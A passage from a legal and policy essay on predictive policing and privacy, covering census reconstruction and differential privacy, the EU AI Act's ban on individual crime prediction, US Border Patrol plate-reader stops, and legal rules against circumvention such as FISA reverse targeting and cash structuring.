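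Some census blocks can be reconstructed without a computer. One in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, and three tables are enough to show that he was a non-Hispanic white man aged 25 to 29. For bigger blocks, the team turned the tables into equations and used software to find whole-number solutions. Only one list of people fits the tables for a block of 16 residents in Jefferson County, Alabama. It includes just one man in his late sixties, and he is listed as white. Anyone who knew his address, sex and age could therefore learn how the Bureau's file recorded his race.

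*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) reports that an earlier version of the reconstruction exactly matched 46.48% of the confidential records on all five characteristics. The Census Bureau gave that figure in a lawsuit over its plans to protect the 2020 census.

The population researchers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in 2022 that the Bureau hadn't calculated how many matches to expect by chance, and compared the experiment to a drug trial without a control group. They ran a simple simulation and concluded that chance would explain most of the matches. Their worry is reasonable, because in a block with several hundred residents, almost any common combination of age and sex will belong to someone, so random guesses will often match.

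Abowd and colleagues reply that Ruggles and Van Riper wrongly let one real person match many invented ones. For example, suppose 1% of people are women aged 50, and somebody reconstructs a block of 100 residents as 100 women aged 50. There is a 63% chance that at least one such woman lives there. If all 100 invented women can match the same real one, this absurd method has an average match rate of 63%. If each real person can be matched only once, the average is 1%.

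The team's better answer concerns people whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one on their block. Someone who guesses the most common one will be wrong about all of them. In blocks it could reconstruct perfectly, the team inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. The other 5% were presumably wrong mainly because the Bureau had swapped some households between areas before making the tables. Chance can't explain that accuracy, though these people are only about 1% of the population.

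Krishnamurty Muralidhar raised a different objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022). He argued that an attacker who finds one set of records that fits the tables has proved nothing if many other sets also fit. Abowd and colleagues, who had begun studying this problem in 2019, calculated how much any two such sets could differ. With ages grouped into 38 bands, the sets had to be identical in 70% of inhabited blocks. But those blocks tend to be small and hold 97 million people, less than a third of the population. Muralidhar's objection still partly applies to everyone else, although no more than about 20% of records nationwide could differ between sets.

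The Bureau's tables did expose people who stood out from their neighbours, as it had said, though the critics were right that a match rate means little without a comparison. We know less about how many people a real attacker could have exposed, because the attacker would first need everyone's address, sex and age. The team found that only 37% of the records in commercial data bought around 2010 agreed with the census on these details.

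In the same experiment, the team could reconstruct the records of 82.9 million people with certainty from 32 sets of tables. Adding two sets on race raised that number by 14.3 million. A regulator who approves statistics one table at a time could easily overlook that increase.

### What differential privacy guarantees

The Bureau protected the 2020 census with *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what gets published. Take two data sets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one person's record. A publishing procedure *M*, which adds random noise, satisfies the definition if for every possible set of results *S*

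Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*]

The number *ε* (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If *ε* is 0.1, including a person's record makes any result at most 1.11 times as likely as leaving it out. If *ε* is 1, the limit is 2.7 times. In the odds formula for joined flags, published results can multiply the odds that a particular record was used by at most *e*^*ε*.

For a simple count, a standard way to achieve an *ε* of 0.5 is to add random noise that averages two in either direction. The noise has to hide the most that one person or household could contribute. If a household can make up to five domestic violence calls, the noise must be five times as large, averaging ten. Subtracting one area's total from the other's would then reveal very little about the corner house, but the totals of seven and five would also be nearly useless to an honest visitor.

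Each new release uses up some of the protection. Ten releases with an *ε* of 0.1 each may together reach 1. The publisher can therefore set a total *ε* in advance and stop releasing tables when it is used up, which is an advantage over checking tables separately. Abowd and colleagues conclude that the 2020 system defeats their attack and still leaves the figures accurate enough for drawing voting districts.

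Differential privacy still lets people draw conclusions about everyone in a place. Abowd and colleagues say the proper aim is to prevent inferences that an attacker could not have made without the person's own record. In the hypothetical town, 500 of the 5,000 people in the flagged places, or 10%, will offend. Noise that adds or subtracts up to two from that count would leave the published rate between 9.96% and 10.04%. Removing one man's record would also hardly change the rate, so an officer can still conclude that he has a 10% risk. Differential privacy allows this because the officer would have reached the same conclusion from the records of the man's neighbours.

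The noise matters much more in very small places. In a building with 20 residents, ten of them future offenders, the same noise could shift the rate from 50% to anything between 40% and 60%. For a house with one occupant, it would hide the true figure. Differential privacy is therefore most useful where a place score is closest to a score for one person, and it barely changes a neighbourhood's score.

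### Past facts and future conduct

All the attacks in these studies recover facts that already exist, such as that the man in the worked example is 60. Researchers can check their answers against a confidential file or by asking the volunteer. Next year's burglaries have not happened yet, so there is no record to check a prediction against. The Census Bureau team's 95% accuracy about race therefore gives no reason to expect similar accuracy about who will offend.

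Someone who re-identifies a phone trace learns where its owner has been. To predict a crime from that, they would need a separate model of how past movements relate to later offending, which is hard to predict because few people offend. If the police used AI to make such a prediction about a named person from the trace alone, they would be profiling that person, which Article 5(1)(d) would probably forbid.

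But the police often want the past fact itself, as in geofence searches, where they ask a company which phones were near a crime. A re-identified trace that places someone at a burglary is arguably an "objective and verifiable" fact linked to a crime. Once an officer has used such a fact to assess that person's involvement, the ban's final exclusion may let software support the assessment. The police could then have more freedom to use AI on that person than before they knew the name.

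## When does a flagged route or company amount to a flagged person?

Police can look up a car's registered keeper from its number plate, which takes much less work than finding out whose phone an unnamed record belongs to. A score for one car's journeys is therefore very close to a score for its driver, even if the software never uses a name. Customs officers learn much less about any one importer from a score for a shipping lane, because hundreds of importers may use the lane.

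Whether a flagged route amounts to a flagged person depends on how many people share the score. Recital 42 of the AI Act accepts known trafficking routes as a basis for predicting where drugs will turn up. Suppose customs officers flag a shipping lane that carries 5,000 containers a month for 600 importers. The flag raises the estimated risk of every container equally, so the officers need some other reason to choose which ones to open.

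Suppose police flag a motorway that 20,000 cars use in a day, and their software then adds conditions about the trip. Only 400 of the cars set out from a certain distant city. Of those, 20 headed home within a day, and one of the 20 took back roads. Each condition describes a route, but together they shrink the anonymity set from 20,000 cars to one.

### The US Border Patrol's plate readers

The US Border Patrol scores individual cars in much this way. Its programme shows in unusual detail how police can go from flagging a route to flagging a person, though it isn't a test of Article 5(1)(d), because EU law doesn't govern what an American agency does on American roads.

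Tau and Burke (2025) investigated the programme for the Associated Press in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*. They interviewed eight former officials with direct knowledge of it and read thousands of pages of court and government documents. Roadside cameras photograph number plates, and software converts each picture to text and attaches a location. An algorithm then flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents inspect the flagged "pattern of life" and may pass a tip to local police, who find a traffic violation, pull the car over and question the driver.

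Officers call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops, because the traffic violation hides the tip. The violation can be as minor as a dangling air freshener. The Border Patrol chose its own criteria for suspicion, which have included driving on backcountry roads, using a rental car and making a short trip to the border region. Tau and Burke couldn't establish how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround.

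The programme started about a decade ago to fight smuggling, and early policy described it partly in terms of places. According to a 2017 government document, the agency might hide cameras while investigating "an area of interest or smuggling route" and would remove them afterwards, but some cameras have become permanent. The agency has also drawn on plate readers run by other agencies and private companies, and for a time it had access to at least 1,600 readers in 22 states through the company Flock Safety. Agents can learn which cars use a road from a few cameras there, but cameras in many states let them follow a car from city to city. In one document, an official boasted of tracing a vehicle through Dallas, Little Rock and Atlanta.

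### Two stops in Texas

On 16 March 2022, a sheriff's deputy near San Antonio stopped Alek Schott, who was driving home to Houston from a work trip. Border Patrol agents had asked for the stop. They knew that Schott had driven to Carrizo Springs and back, spent the night at a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border, and met a female colleague there in the morning. The hotel stay and the meeting go well beyond a route, so before the stop the agents were already looking into one man's movements and contacts.

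The deputy, Joel Babb, told Schott that he had drifted out of his lane. According to Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026), Schott's dashcam later showed that he hadn't. Schott refused to let Babb search his truck, so Babb called for a police dog. Footage shows the handler gesturing at the dog before it put its paws on the truck. The handler recorded this as a positive alert, and officers then searched the truck for 40 minutes and found nothing.

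Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo's case, from February 2025, shows the difference between flagging a road and flagging a vehicle even more clearly. He was driving south on US Route 77, which state and federal authorities watch for trafficking. Thousands of people could have driven on it that week without attracting attention, but the Border Patrol had told police in Kingsville that a particular black Dodge pickup with a white trailer might contain contraband. An officer stopped him for driving at 50 miles per hour in a 45 zone.

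Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search, which turned up no contraband. The officer arrested him anyway on suspicion of money laundering, because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Gutierrez Lugo's supervisor said the money came from customers, who usually paid the firm in cash to take parcels to their families in Mexico. Prosecutors never charged him and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the cash and the vehicle. The owner of the firm estimates he spent $20,000 on lawyers.

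The pickup was a company vehicle, so its travel history may not have been the driver's own. The problem is worse with rental cars, because the plate's travel record may include trips by a dozen earlier customers. A vehicle score can therefore get a driver arrested even when it doesn't describe him accurately.

### How often the flags are right

A former agent who worked on pattern detection in California told Tau and Burke that the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned what to look for. Another former official, from a different part of the border, said they knew of no successful seizure based solely on plate patterns. Babb, after finding nothing in Schott's truck, said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

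None of these is a measurement. The agent was recalling his own successes, perhaps only in cases he thought strong enough to pass on. Babb was speaking offhand about searches in general, and some of his searches may not have involved plate readers.

Even so, the figures help us estimate how strong a flag would have to be. Suppose one car in 1,000 on a highway carries contraband. For 10% of flagged cars to carry it, the flag must multiply the odds by 111, which is ten times the strength of the place flag in the hypothetical town. For 85%, it must multiply them by about 5,700. An overnight trip to a border town is unlikely to be that strong a sign, because many people make such trips for ordinary reasons.

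U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, says it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that their use is governed by a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework", federal law and the constitution. The agency declines to describe operations, citing national security. A former official offered a better defence, saying that agents had always developed hunches about smugglers' cars and routes, then looked for a lawful reason to stop them. The software does make that old practice more thorough, but a roadside agent can have hunches only about passing cars, whereas the algorithm covers millions of drivers, most of whom no agent would have noticed.

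Senator Ed Markey (2025), a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to CBP four days after the investigation appeared and told it to stop using the system immediately. He argued that the practice may violate the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches and seizures. He also asked whether CBP had tested the algorithm's accuracy before using it, how many flags had led to stops or arrests, and how many had later proved unjustified. The answers would do more to settle the argument between the former officials than further interviews would.

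Other Democrats objected too. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program*, quote Representative Dan Goldman as saying "Driving isn't probable cause" and note that the programme has operated under presidents of both parties.

Schott sued, and on 28 September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable for an unconstitutional traffic-stop scheme, as his lawyers announced in *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (Institute for Justice, 2026). Putman (2026), in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, reports that the verdict centred on evidence that Schott hadn't committed the traffic violation and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The jury could reach that verdict against the county without deciding whether a federal agency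 may score people's journeys. A deputy who followed a flagged car until its driver made a real mistake would be harder to sue. Babb testified that Texas traffic law offers "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

### Other flagged drivers

The same kind of stop may be spreading beyond the Border Patrol. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, written by Jay Stanley (2026) for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes the case of Grace Knowles, a young woman on a road trip through several states in September 2025. An officer pulled her over after she left New Orleans, supposedly for staying too long in the left lane. He later told her that he worked for the FBI and that a scan of her plate had shown suspicious travel patterns. He then showed her a map of where cameras had recorded her car.

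She said the officer thought she was lying about having been in New Orleans because he had no camera records of her there, and that she convinced him with a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. This is one person's recollection, and Stanley suggests only that the stop may have been part of the Border Patrol programme. With a large data set, it is easy to make the officer's mistake of treating missing records as evidence about the driver, when the cameras might not have covered the places she went.

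In another of Stanley's cases, police targeted a man for driving back and forth between Wisconsin and Michigan, where cannabis is legal. So many people make that trip that the route alone is almost useless for identifying a suspect. Police could single him out only because plate records let them find a car that had made the trip repeatedly.

Flock has also advertised software that finds vehicles often seen together, so a driver could come under suspicion because of someone else's route. That suspicion would be one step further removed from anything the driver had done. Relatives, colleagues and neighbours who commute at the same time would be most likely to be flagged this way.

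### When the "vehicle" is a bank record

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported that the Border Patrol also has units, called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, that analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police. Police then stop drivers who are not suspected of any specific crime.

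The evidence comes mainly from the case of Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana in May. A Border Patrol analyst wrote that he had seen "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", in a government document that Olson received during his prosecution and gave to 404 Media. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, the analyst also reviewed Olson's arrest and criminal history. He passed his findings to the Montana Highway Patrol, and a sergeant stopped Olson, officially for an obstructed number plate.

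The sergeant described the tip differently. In his account, quoted in The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*, the analyst had identified "a vehicle that had indicators of possible narcotics trafficking". The analyst had assessed a man using his financial and criminal records, but by the time the tip reached the roadside, it was about a vehicle. If a law banned predictions about people but allowed them about vehicles, an inspector who read only the sergeant's report could conclude that nobody had broken it.

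Olson did have cannabis products in the car, from his job at a licensed farm in California, and prosecutors charged him with intending to distribute them as well as with driving under the influence. The analyst's suspicion therefore had some basis, but that doesn't show the method is accurate, because the document came to light only through the prosecution. A driver whom police search and release will rarely receive such a document.

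Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers* (2026) goes further than the evidence when it describes the government collecting bank records in bulk and feeding them to an algorithm. The quoted parts of the analyst's document mention only information in "law enforcement-sensitive systems", and CBP refuses to say what financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants. It is also unclear how much of the work is automated, since a person with access to the right databases could have found Olson without any AI.

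### "Vehicle-focused, not person-focused"

The European Commission describes number-plate readers as "vehicle-focused, not person-focused", and for that reason distinguishes ordinary plate reading from assessing individuals. The description fits a camera that only checks passing cars against a list of stolen ones.

It fits the American programme poorly, and the Commission warns about using plate records to reconstruct someone's travel patterns. Evaluating a person's movements can be profiling, and software that analyses months of a car's journeys to assess whether its driver is probably smuggling evaluates those movements even if it hasn't looked up the driver's name. If a European police force did this with AI and relied on nothing else, Article 5(1)(d) would probably forbid it. An overnight trip is an objective fact, but it isn't directly linked to a crime.

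A European force could get around that conclusion. It could add a driver's criminal record, as the American analyst did with Olson, or have analysts choose the cars by hand. It might also describe the whole operation as national security, as CBP does when journalists ask about its own, though the AI Act exempts only systems used exclusively for national security.

The Netherlands had a closer equivalent before the AI Act existed. Amnesty International's *We Sense Trouble* (2020) describes the Sensing project in Roermond, a town with a large outlet shopping centre. Cameras read the plates of cars driving in and around the town, and software scored each car on the risk that its occupants were coming to steal. Police could then stop the high-scoring cars. They were looking for travelling pickpockets and shoplifters, whom they called "mobile bandits". Amnesty found that the police had defined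 this category around people from Eastern Europe, and that an Eastern European number plate could raise a car's score.

The country on a number plate describes a car, but it is also a good proxy for the nationality of the people inside, and nationality is one of the personal characteristics that Recital 42 lists. The software in Roermond could work without identifying anybody because the police meant to meet the people it flagged within minutes. Leaving out names is therefore a much weaker safeguard than it is on a crime map, where a score covers whoever happens to live or walk in an area. A score for a car on an approach road covers only the few people in it, and an officer can wave that car into a lay-by.

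A score for a car is about the car when it predicts something about the car, such as that it is stolen or has false plates. The prediction in Roermond was about shoplifting, which is something the people inside might do, so the car was only the means of finding them. A defender of the Commission's view could reply that the police would stop the same car whoever was driving it, and so were judging the vehicle. But they would still be stopping it because of a prediction about what the people inside would do.

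### How many people are in a company?

Companies vary even more than routes in how many people they represent. The same tax fraud model can score both a multinational and a self-employed plumber.

Paragraph 216 of the Commission's guidelines covers sole traders, for whom the exemption for companies doesn't work because the trader and the business are legally the same person. If a tax authority predicts that a self-employed plumber's business will commit criminal fraud, it has predicted that the plumber will, and the ban can apply if the other conditions are met. A neighbour who does the same work through a limited company, as its only director and with no staff, is just as exposed to such a prediction. But the company is a separate legal person, so a literal reader could put the prediction outside the ban.

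More than nine in ten EU businesses have fewer than ten people working in them, and many consist of a single person. An exemption for companies therefore covers many scores that are in effect scores of one or two people.

When only certain people in a company could have committed an offence, the anonymity set is those people, not the whole staff. Suppose a model flags a company with 2,000 employees for a false tax return, and one of them is responsible. An investigator who picked an employee at random would be right 0.05% of the time. But if only two directors and a finance manager could have prepared the return, anyone who knows that has three candidates, and a company registry may list the two directors.

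A bank's system that looks for unusual payments between companies assesses conduct that has already taken place, which is why Recital 42 allows it. But the Commission treats the case as borderline once someone adds personal data to the transactions. If the bank adds the owner's nationality or home address, two firms with identical payments could get different scores because of who owns them.

An auditor could check for this by rerunning the same transactions with a different owner's details. If the score changes, the owner's traits are affecting it. Datta and colleagues use this influence test for proxies, but with loan applicants instead of companies. The test wouldn't help the plumber, because his transactions are his own conduct. The system would be assessing him even if the bank added no details about him.

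Customs scoring can include the importer's record as well as the route and the declared cargo. A large importer's record reflects the work of many employees over many years, but the record of someone who imports furniture alone is a personal history of compliance and mistakes. Using the record is reasonable in both cases, because past false declarations are verifiable and much better evidence than a birthplace. Relying on such facts might also keep the system outside the ban. But an official who calls the result a score for a consignment is describing only part of what the software assesses, and a person inspected every month because of one old error is affected in much the same way whether the form names them or a container.

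The Gutierrez Lugo case combined a route with a company. The truck belonged to a business, the cash came from the business's customers, and the suspicious pattern was a delivery run. None of these was a judgement about the character of the driver, who was the person the police could reach when they acted.

### Counting the people behind a score

These cases suggest two questions about any score for a route or a company: how many people does the route or company involve, and whom does the authority act on because of the score? The law doesn't use this test, but the test separates the cases better than the label "route" or "company" does.

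| Scored unit | People behind the score | Whom the authority acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping lane | Everyone involved with hundreds of importers | Importers whose containers officers choose to open |
| Highway with extra patrols | Everyone who drives on it | Nobody in particular, unless officers stop cars |
| One car's journeys | The driver and anyone who shares the car | Whoever is driving when police stop it |
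| Large company's tax return | The few people who could have falsified it | The company at first, then perhaps those few |
| Sole trader's accounts | One person | That person |

A score should count as a prediction about a person if it reflects the activity of very few people and the authority uses it to decide how to treat one of them. A score for one car's journeys or a sole trader's accounts meets both conditions. A score for a highway meets neither as long as the police only drive along it.

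The cases in the middle of the table are harder to judge. If customs officers flag a route shared by 600 importers but keep opening the containers of just one, the route's score can't explain their choice, because it is the same for all 600. An inspector should look for the reason they chose that importer, which could be a second score, a tip or an officer's dislike of a foreign name.

Counting the people at a flagged address can also mislead. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes ELITE, a tool that the data company Palantir built for US immigration officers. It compiles files on people whom the government might deport, maps where they may live and gives each location an "Address Confidence" score. The score estimates whether the person in the file will be at that address, so it is a prediction about a person even if several people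 live there. The other residents don't make anyone more anonymous, and they may be at home when the officers arrive.

It is harder to determine from outside whom the authority acts on, because an inspector can't find the answer in the software. Somebody has to record that a score led to a stop. Babb testified that his reports usually described whisper stops as "subsequent to prior knowledge", which gave a reader almost no information, and former officials said that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing how it used its cameras. Such secrecy could defeat a better-drafted rule as easily as it could defeat Article 5(1)(d). In October 2026, Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) reported a federal ruling on an earlier step, the search of the plate records. A rule at that step has a practical advantage, because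 a database can log every search automatically, whatever reason the officer later gives for the stop.

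## How have laws and courts dealt with permitted steps that lead to a forbidden result?

An American bank customer may deposit $9,000 in cash on Monday and another $9,000 on Tuesday, but doing so is a crime if the customer split the money to stop the bank from reporting a large deposit. The law against this is an *anti-circumvention rule*, which extends a ban to otherwise permitted steps when they produce or aim at the forbidden result.

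Lawmakers and judges have made rules against reaching a forbidden result through permitted steps for cash, credit scores, foreign espionage and phone records. The rules differ in what triggers them and who has to prove it. A useful test for all of them is a police officer who takes a lawful burglary map, uses the electoral roll to find out who lives on the worst street, and picks one resident to watch.

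### Using a place's score to profile a person

Article 5(1)(d) has no anti-circumvention clause, but the European Commission's guidelines partly make up for that. Under paragraph 213, if an AI system scores a place and then uses the score "as an aspect in the profiling of a person", the Commission regards the system as person-based, and the ban covers it in principle. The example is a system that predicts someone will offend, based partly on the high crime rate where they live.

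To prevent circumvention, the Commission's test in paragraph 202 requires added factors to be "real, substantial and meaningful". A police force therefore couldn't make a banned system lawful by adding an irrelevant fact, such as each resident's shoe size.

These two paragraphs work well against software that carries out every step, but they are much weaker against the officer with the electoral roll. Paragraph 213 applies when an AI system both scores the place and profiles the person, and here the software has only scored the street. Sorting the residents in a spreadsheet may be profiling under the GDPR, but it doesn't involve an AI system.

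On the Commission's reading, an officer who uses a burglary map to pick out residents probably falls outside the ban. Paragraph 206 contrasts software that supports a human's assessment with the banned situations, in which the AI system makes the assessment itself. The opposing argument rests on the article's wording, which bans the "use of an AI system for making risk assessments of natural persons". A police force that runs a burglary map to pick out residents is arguably using it for that, even if a human finishes the work.

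That result is uncomfortable because he suspects a man only because of the man's address, one of the traits that Recital 42 says can't be the sole basis for a prediction. The exclusion for human assessments wouldn't help him, since he has no facts about a crime. But he needs it only if the ban applies to him. The Dutch intelligence officers who added suspects to a crime map by hand were working in the same gap in the ban.

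A harder case is a program that lists everyone living on each high-scoring street and lets an officer choose among them. If the program ranks the residents by risk, paragraph 213 applies. If it lists them alphabetically, it calculates nothing about any individual, but each name appears only because of the street's score. A regulator who took the Commission's concern about circumvention seriously would probably treat the alphabetical list as an assessment of the residents.

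The Commission also refers to a 2022 judgment of the EU Court of Justice, *Ligue des droits humains*, about software that searches airline passenger records for possible terrorists and other serious criminals. The Court required staff to review every match individually, without automation and against objective criteria. The Commission thinks this may help define a "human assessment" under Article 5(1)(d). Such a review would help a person whom a computer has flagged, but not one whom an officer comes to suspect on his own, because there would be no match to review.

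National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and they would have to show that an AI system made the assessment. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined. These penalties have been available only since August 2025, so there is little record to judge them by. The Commission points out that data protection and police law still apply where the ban does not. In some countries, those laws may stop an officer from using a register of residents in this way.

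### When a score counts as the decision

A similar split, in which a computer scores and a human decides, had already come up in EU privacy law. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In Germany, the credit agency SCHUFA calculates how likely someone is to repay, and banks use that figure when they decide on loans.

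After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete some of her data. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. If the lender alone had made a decision, Article 22 didn't bind SCHUFA. The lender couldn't have explained the score, because it had never seen the calculation.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing a person's score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with that person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges looked at who had really settled the outcome, and said that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22.

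The article therefore applies when a lender relies heavily on a score, which is difficult for an applicant to show because the lender holds the records of how it treats scores. Once someone has shown it, the agency must show that one of the article's exceptions applies, such as explicit consent or a law that authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. People can enforce their right under the article through a data protection authority or a court. The ruling didn't ban credit scores, and the judges left the German court to decide whether a German statute on scoring was a valid exception.

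Heavy reliance is also a matter of degree, so a bank might give the score a 40% weight in a checklist, or have a clerk look at each refusal for a minute, and then argue that it doesn't draw strongly on the score.

The SCHUFA ruling doesn't turn a burglary map into a decision about a resident, because the map doesn't evaluate anyone. SCHUFA's score was about a person from the start, and the dispute was over who had made the decision. Police also fall under the Law Enforcement Directive, which has its own, similar rule on automated decisions. The Court's reasoning could still be useful against the alphabetical list. If officers watched nearly everyone the program displayed, it would be hard to argue that the officers were choosing whom to watch.

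### Estates classified by their residents' origin

The Court of Justice has also ruled on a law that classifies places, Denmark's public housing law. It sorts estates of at least 1,000 residents by employment, crime, education and income. An estate that does badly on at least two of these is a "vulnerable" area. If immigrants from "non-Western" countries and their descendants have also made up more than half of its residents for five years, it becomes a "transformation area". The landlord must then sell, demolish or convert enough family public housing to bring it down to at most 40% of homes there by 2030. Tenants can lose their leases as a result.

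The law does not apply to tenants by name, and a tenant of Danish descent on such an estate can lose a home as easily as a neighbour born in Somalia. But tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen argued that the law discriminated by ethnic origin. In December 2025, in case C-417/23, the Court of Justice held that it might discriminate in this way and left the decision to the Danish court. That court must compare these tenants with people on estates that have similar social problems but fewer residents of non-Western origin. If it finds no direct discrimination, it must still consider whether the law puts some ethnic groups at a particular disadvantage, and whether Denmark can justify that.

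In a 2015 Bulgarian case, an electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up, out of reach, in a mostly Roma district, but at 1.7 metres elsewhere. The woman who complained kept a shop in the district and wasn't Roma. The Court of Justice held that the ban on ethnic discrimination could protect her too, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours.

In such cases, the EU's Race Equality Directive sets a burden of proof that is unusually favourable to the complainant. They must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the other side must then prove that there was none. The complainant doesn't have to show a hostile motive. These rules would help people challenge the French and Dutch systems that put residents' origins into a place's score, but the directive covers fields such as employment, housing and services, and probably not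 police patrols. It also wouldn't help a resident whom an officer picked from a high-scoring street for reasons unconnected with ethnicity.

### Choosing a foreigner to watch an American

American intelligence law has the longest record of a rule that depends on purpose. In 2008, Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, letting agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Agencies may not target Americans anywhere, or anyone known to be in the United States. An agency could try to get around this by targeting a foreigner who often writes to the American it wants to monitor.

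The statute therefore also forbids collection when "the purpose of such acquisition is to target a particular, known person" believed to be in the United States. This practice is called *reverse targeting*. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, describes it as using someone abroad as a pretext.

People outside the government are poorly placed to prove a pretext because the collection is secret. An analyst must have reason to expect foreign intelligence from the target, and a special surveillance court reviews the procedures each year. Overseers who suspect reverse targeting must infer the analyst's motive largely from the agency's own records, which is very hard if the foreigner is of some interest in their own right.

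According to PCLOB, the National Security Agency (NSA) followed its targeting procedures at least 99.82% of the time between June 2021 and November 2024, and the FBI at least 99.96%. These figures don't show how often reverse targeting happened, because they cover every kind of targeting error, including late notifications and faulty paperwork, and because undetected pretexts are counted as compliance.

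Outside scrutiny has also been slow and limited. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2025) did not release its compliance assessment for the second half of 2022 until July 2025. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had one member left when it published its 2026 report, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), complained that the report left out a secret interpretation of section 702 that affects Americans' privacy.

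### Searches after the collection

The greater weakness appears after the agencies have collected the messages. When an agency targets a foreigner for a good reason, it also collects any messages that person writes to Americans. The FBI receives what is collected from about 3% of all targets, and it can search those messages for a particular American's name or email address. The ban on reverse targeting doesn't apply, because nobody chose the foreigner in order to reach the American.

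Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told Congress that promising to target only foreigners while searching the collected data for Americans is a "semantic sleight of hand". She cites FBI totals of up to 3.4 million such searches in 2021, about 200,000 in 2022, 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) gives a figure of 7,413 for 2025. Much of the early drop came from a software change that made agents opt in to searching section 702 data rather than opt out.

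The searches had their own purpose rule, which required them to be reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence. The FBI still ran one search covering more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, which it justified by an allegation of foreign influence. Agents also searched for more than 100 people involved in protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and the FBI again described the purpose as foreign intelligence.

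The 2024 total is probably too low. The FBI had a filter that let agents pick from a list of people in contact with a target and read their messages. The FBI didn't count this as searching, but the Justice Department later decided that it was. PCLOB thinks the extra risk to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter mostly returned material that the agent's original search had already found. Even if that's right, for a time neither Congress nor the court knew how many searches there had been. Any rule that limits or counts "searches" has this weakness if the agency it applies to can decide what a search is.

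In April 2024, Congress tightened the rules by requiring approval before the FBI searches for an American and banning FBI searches made only to find evidence of a crime. PCLOB reports that 98.5% of the FBI's searches for Americans complied with the rules between April and November of that year. An amendment to require a warrant or similar court order failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

PCLOB defends the searches by arguing that they involve no new collection and can be urgent. In one 2023 case, they helped the FBI stop a man who had chosen infrastructure sites to attack, less than a month after the FBI first identified him. Goitein replies that the government could apparently have obtained a warrant or consent, or invoked an emergency, in every successful case it has cited. She also argues that warrants would be manageable because, if the FBI first checked whether the American had been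 in contact with a target, about 98% of searches would not need one. At the 2024 level, that would leave roughly 110 applications.

Courts disagree about whether the search is a separate event. The surveillance court has approved such searches, but in December 2024 a federal judge in New York ruled that those in *United States v. Hasbajrami* violated the Constitution.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but orders issued before then remain in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a Brennan Center calculation that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. In late November, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that two senior Democrats wanted to renew Section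 702 before the newly elected Congress sits. Renewal was still unsettled in early December.

A purpose rule on crime maps would probably fail in much the same way. A police force could make its burglary map without any resident in mind, and an officer could look up the residents a month later.

### Adding up cash deposits

Since the 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A bank must treat several transactions on one day as a single transaction if it knows that they are by or for the same person and together exceed the limit, whatever the reason for splitting them. This rule does not cover deposits spread over several days or several banks, so in 1986 Congress also made it a crime to split a transaction in order to evade the report, a practice lawyers call *structuring*.

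To convict someone of structuring, prosecutors must prove that the person knew about the reporting rule and split the money to avoid it. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000, and when he learned that it would have to report a large cash payment, he went from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four because the government hadn't shown that he knew splitting the money was illegal. Congress changed the law the same year so that prosecutors no longer had to prove this.

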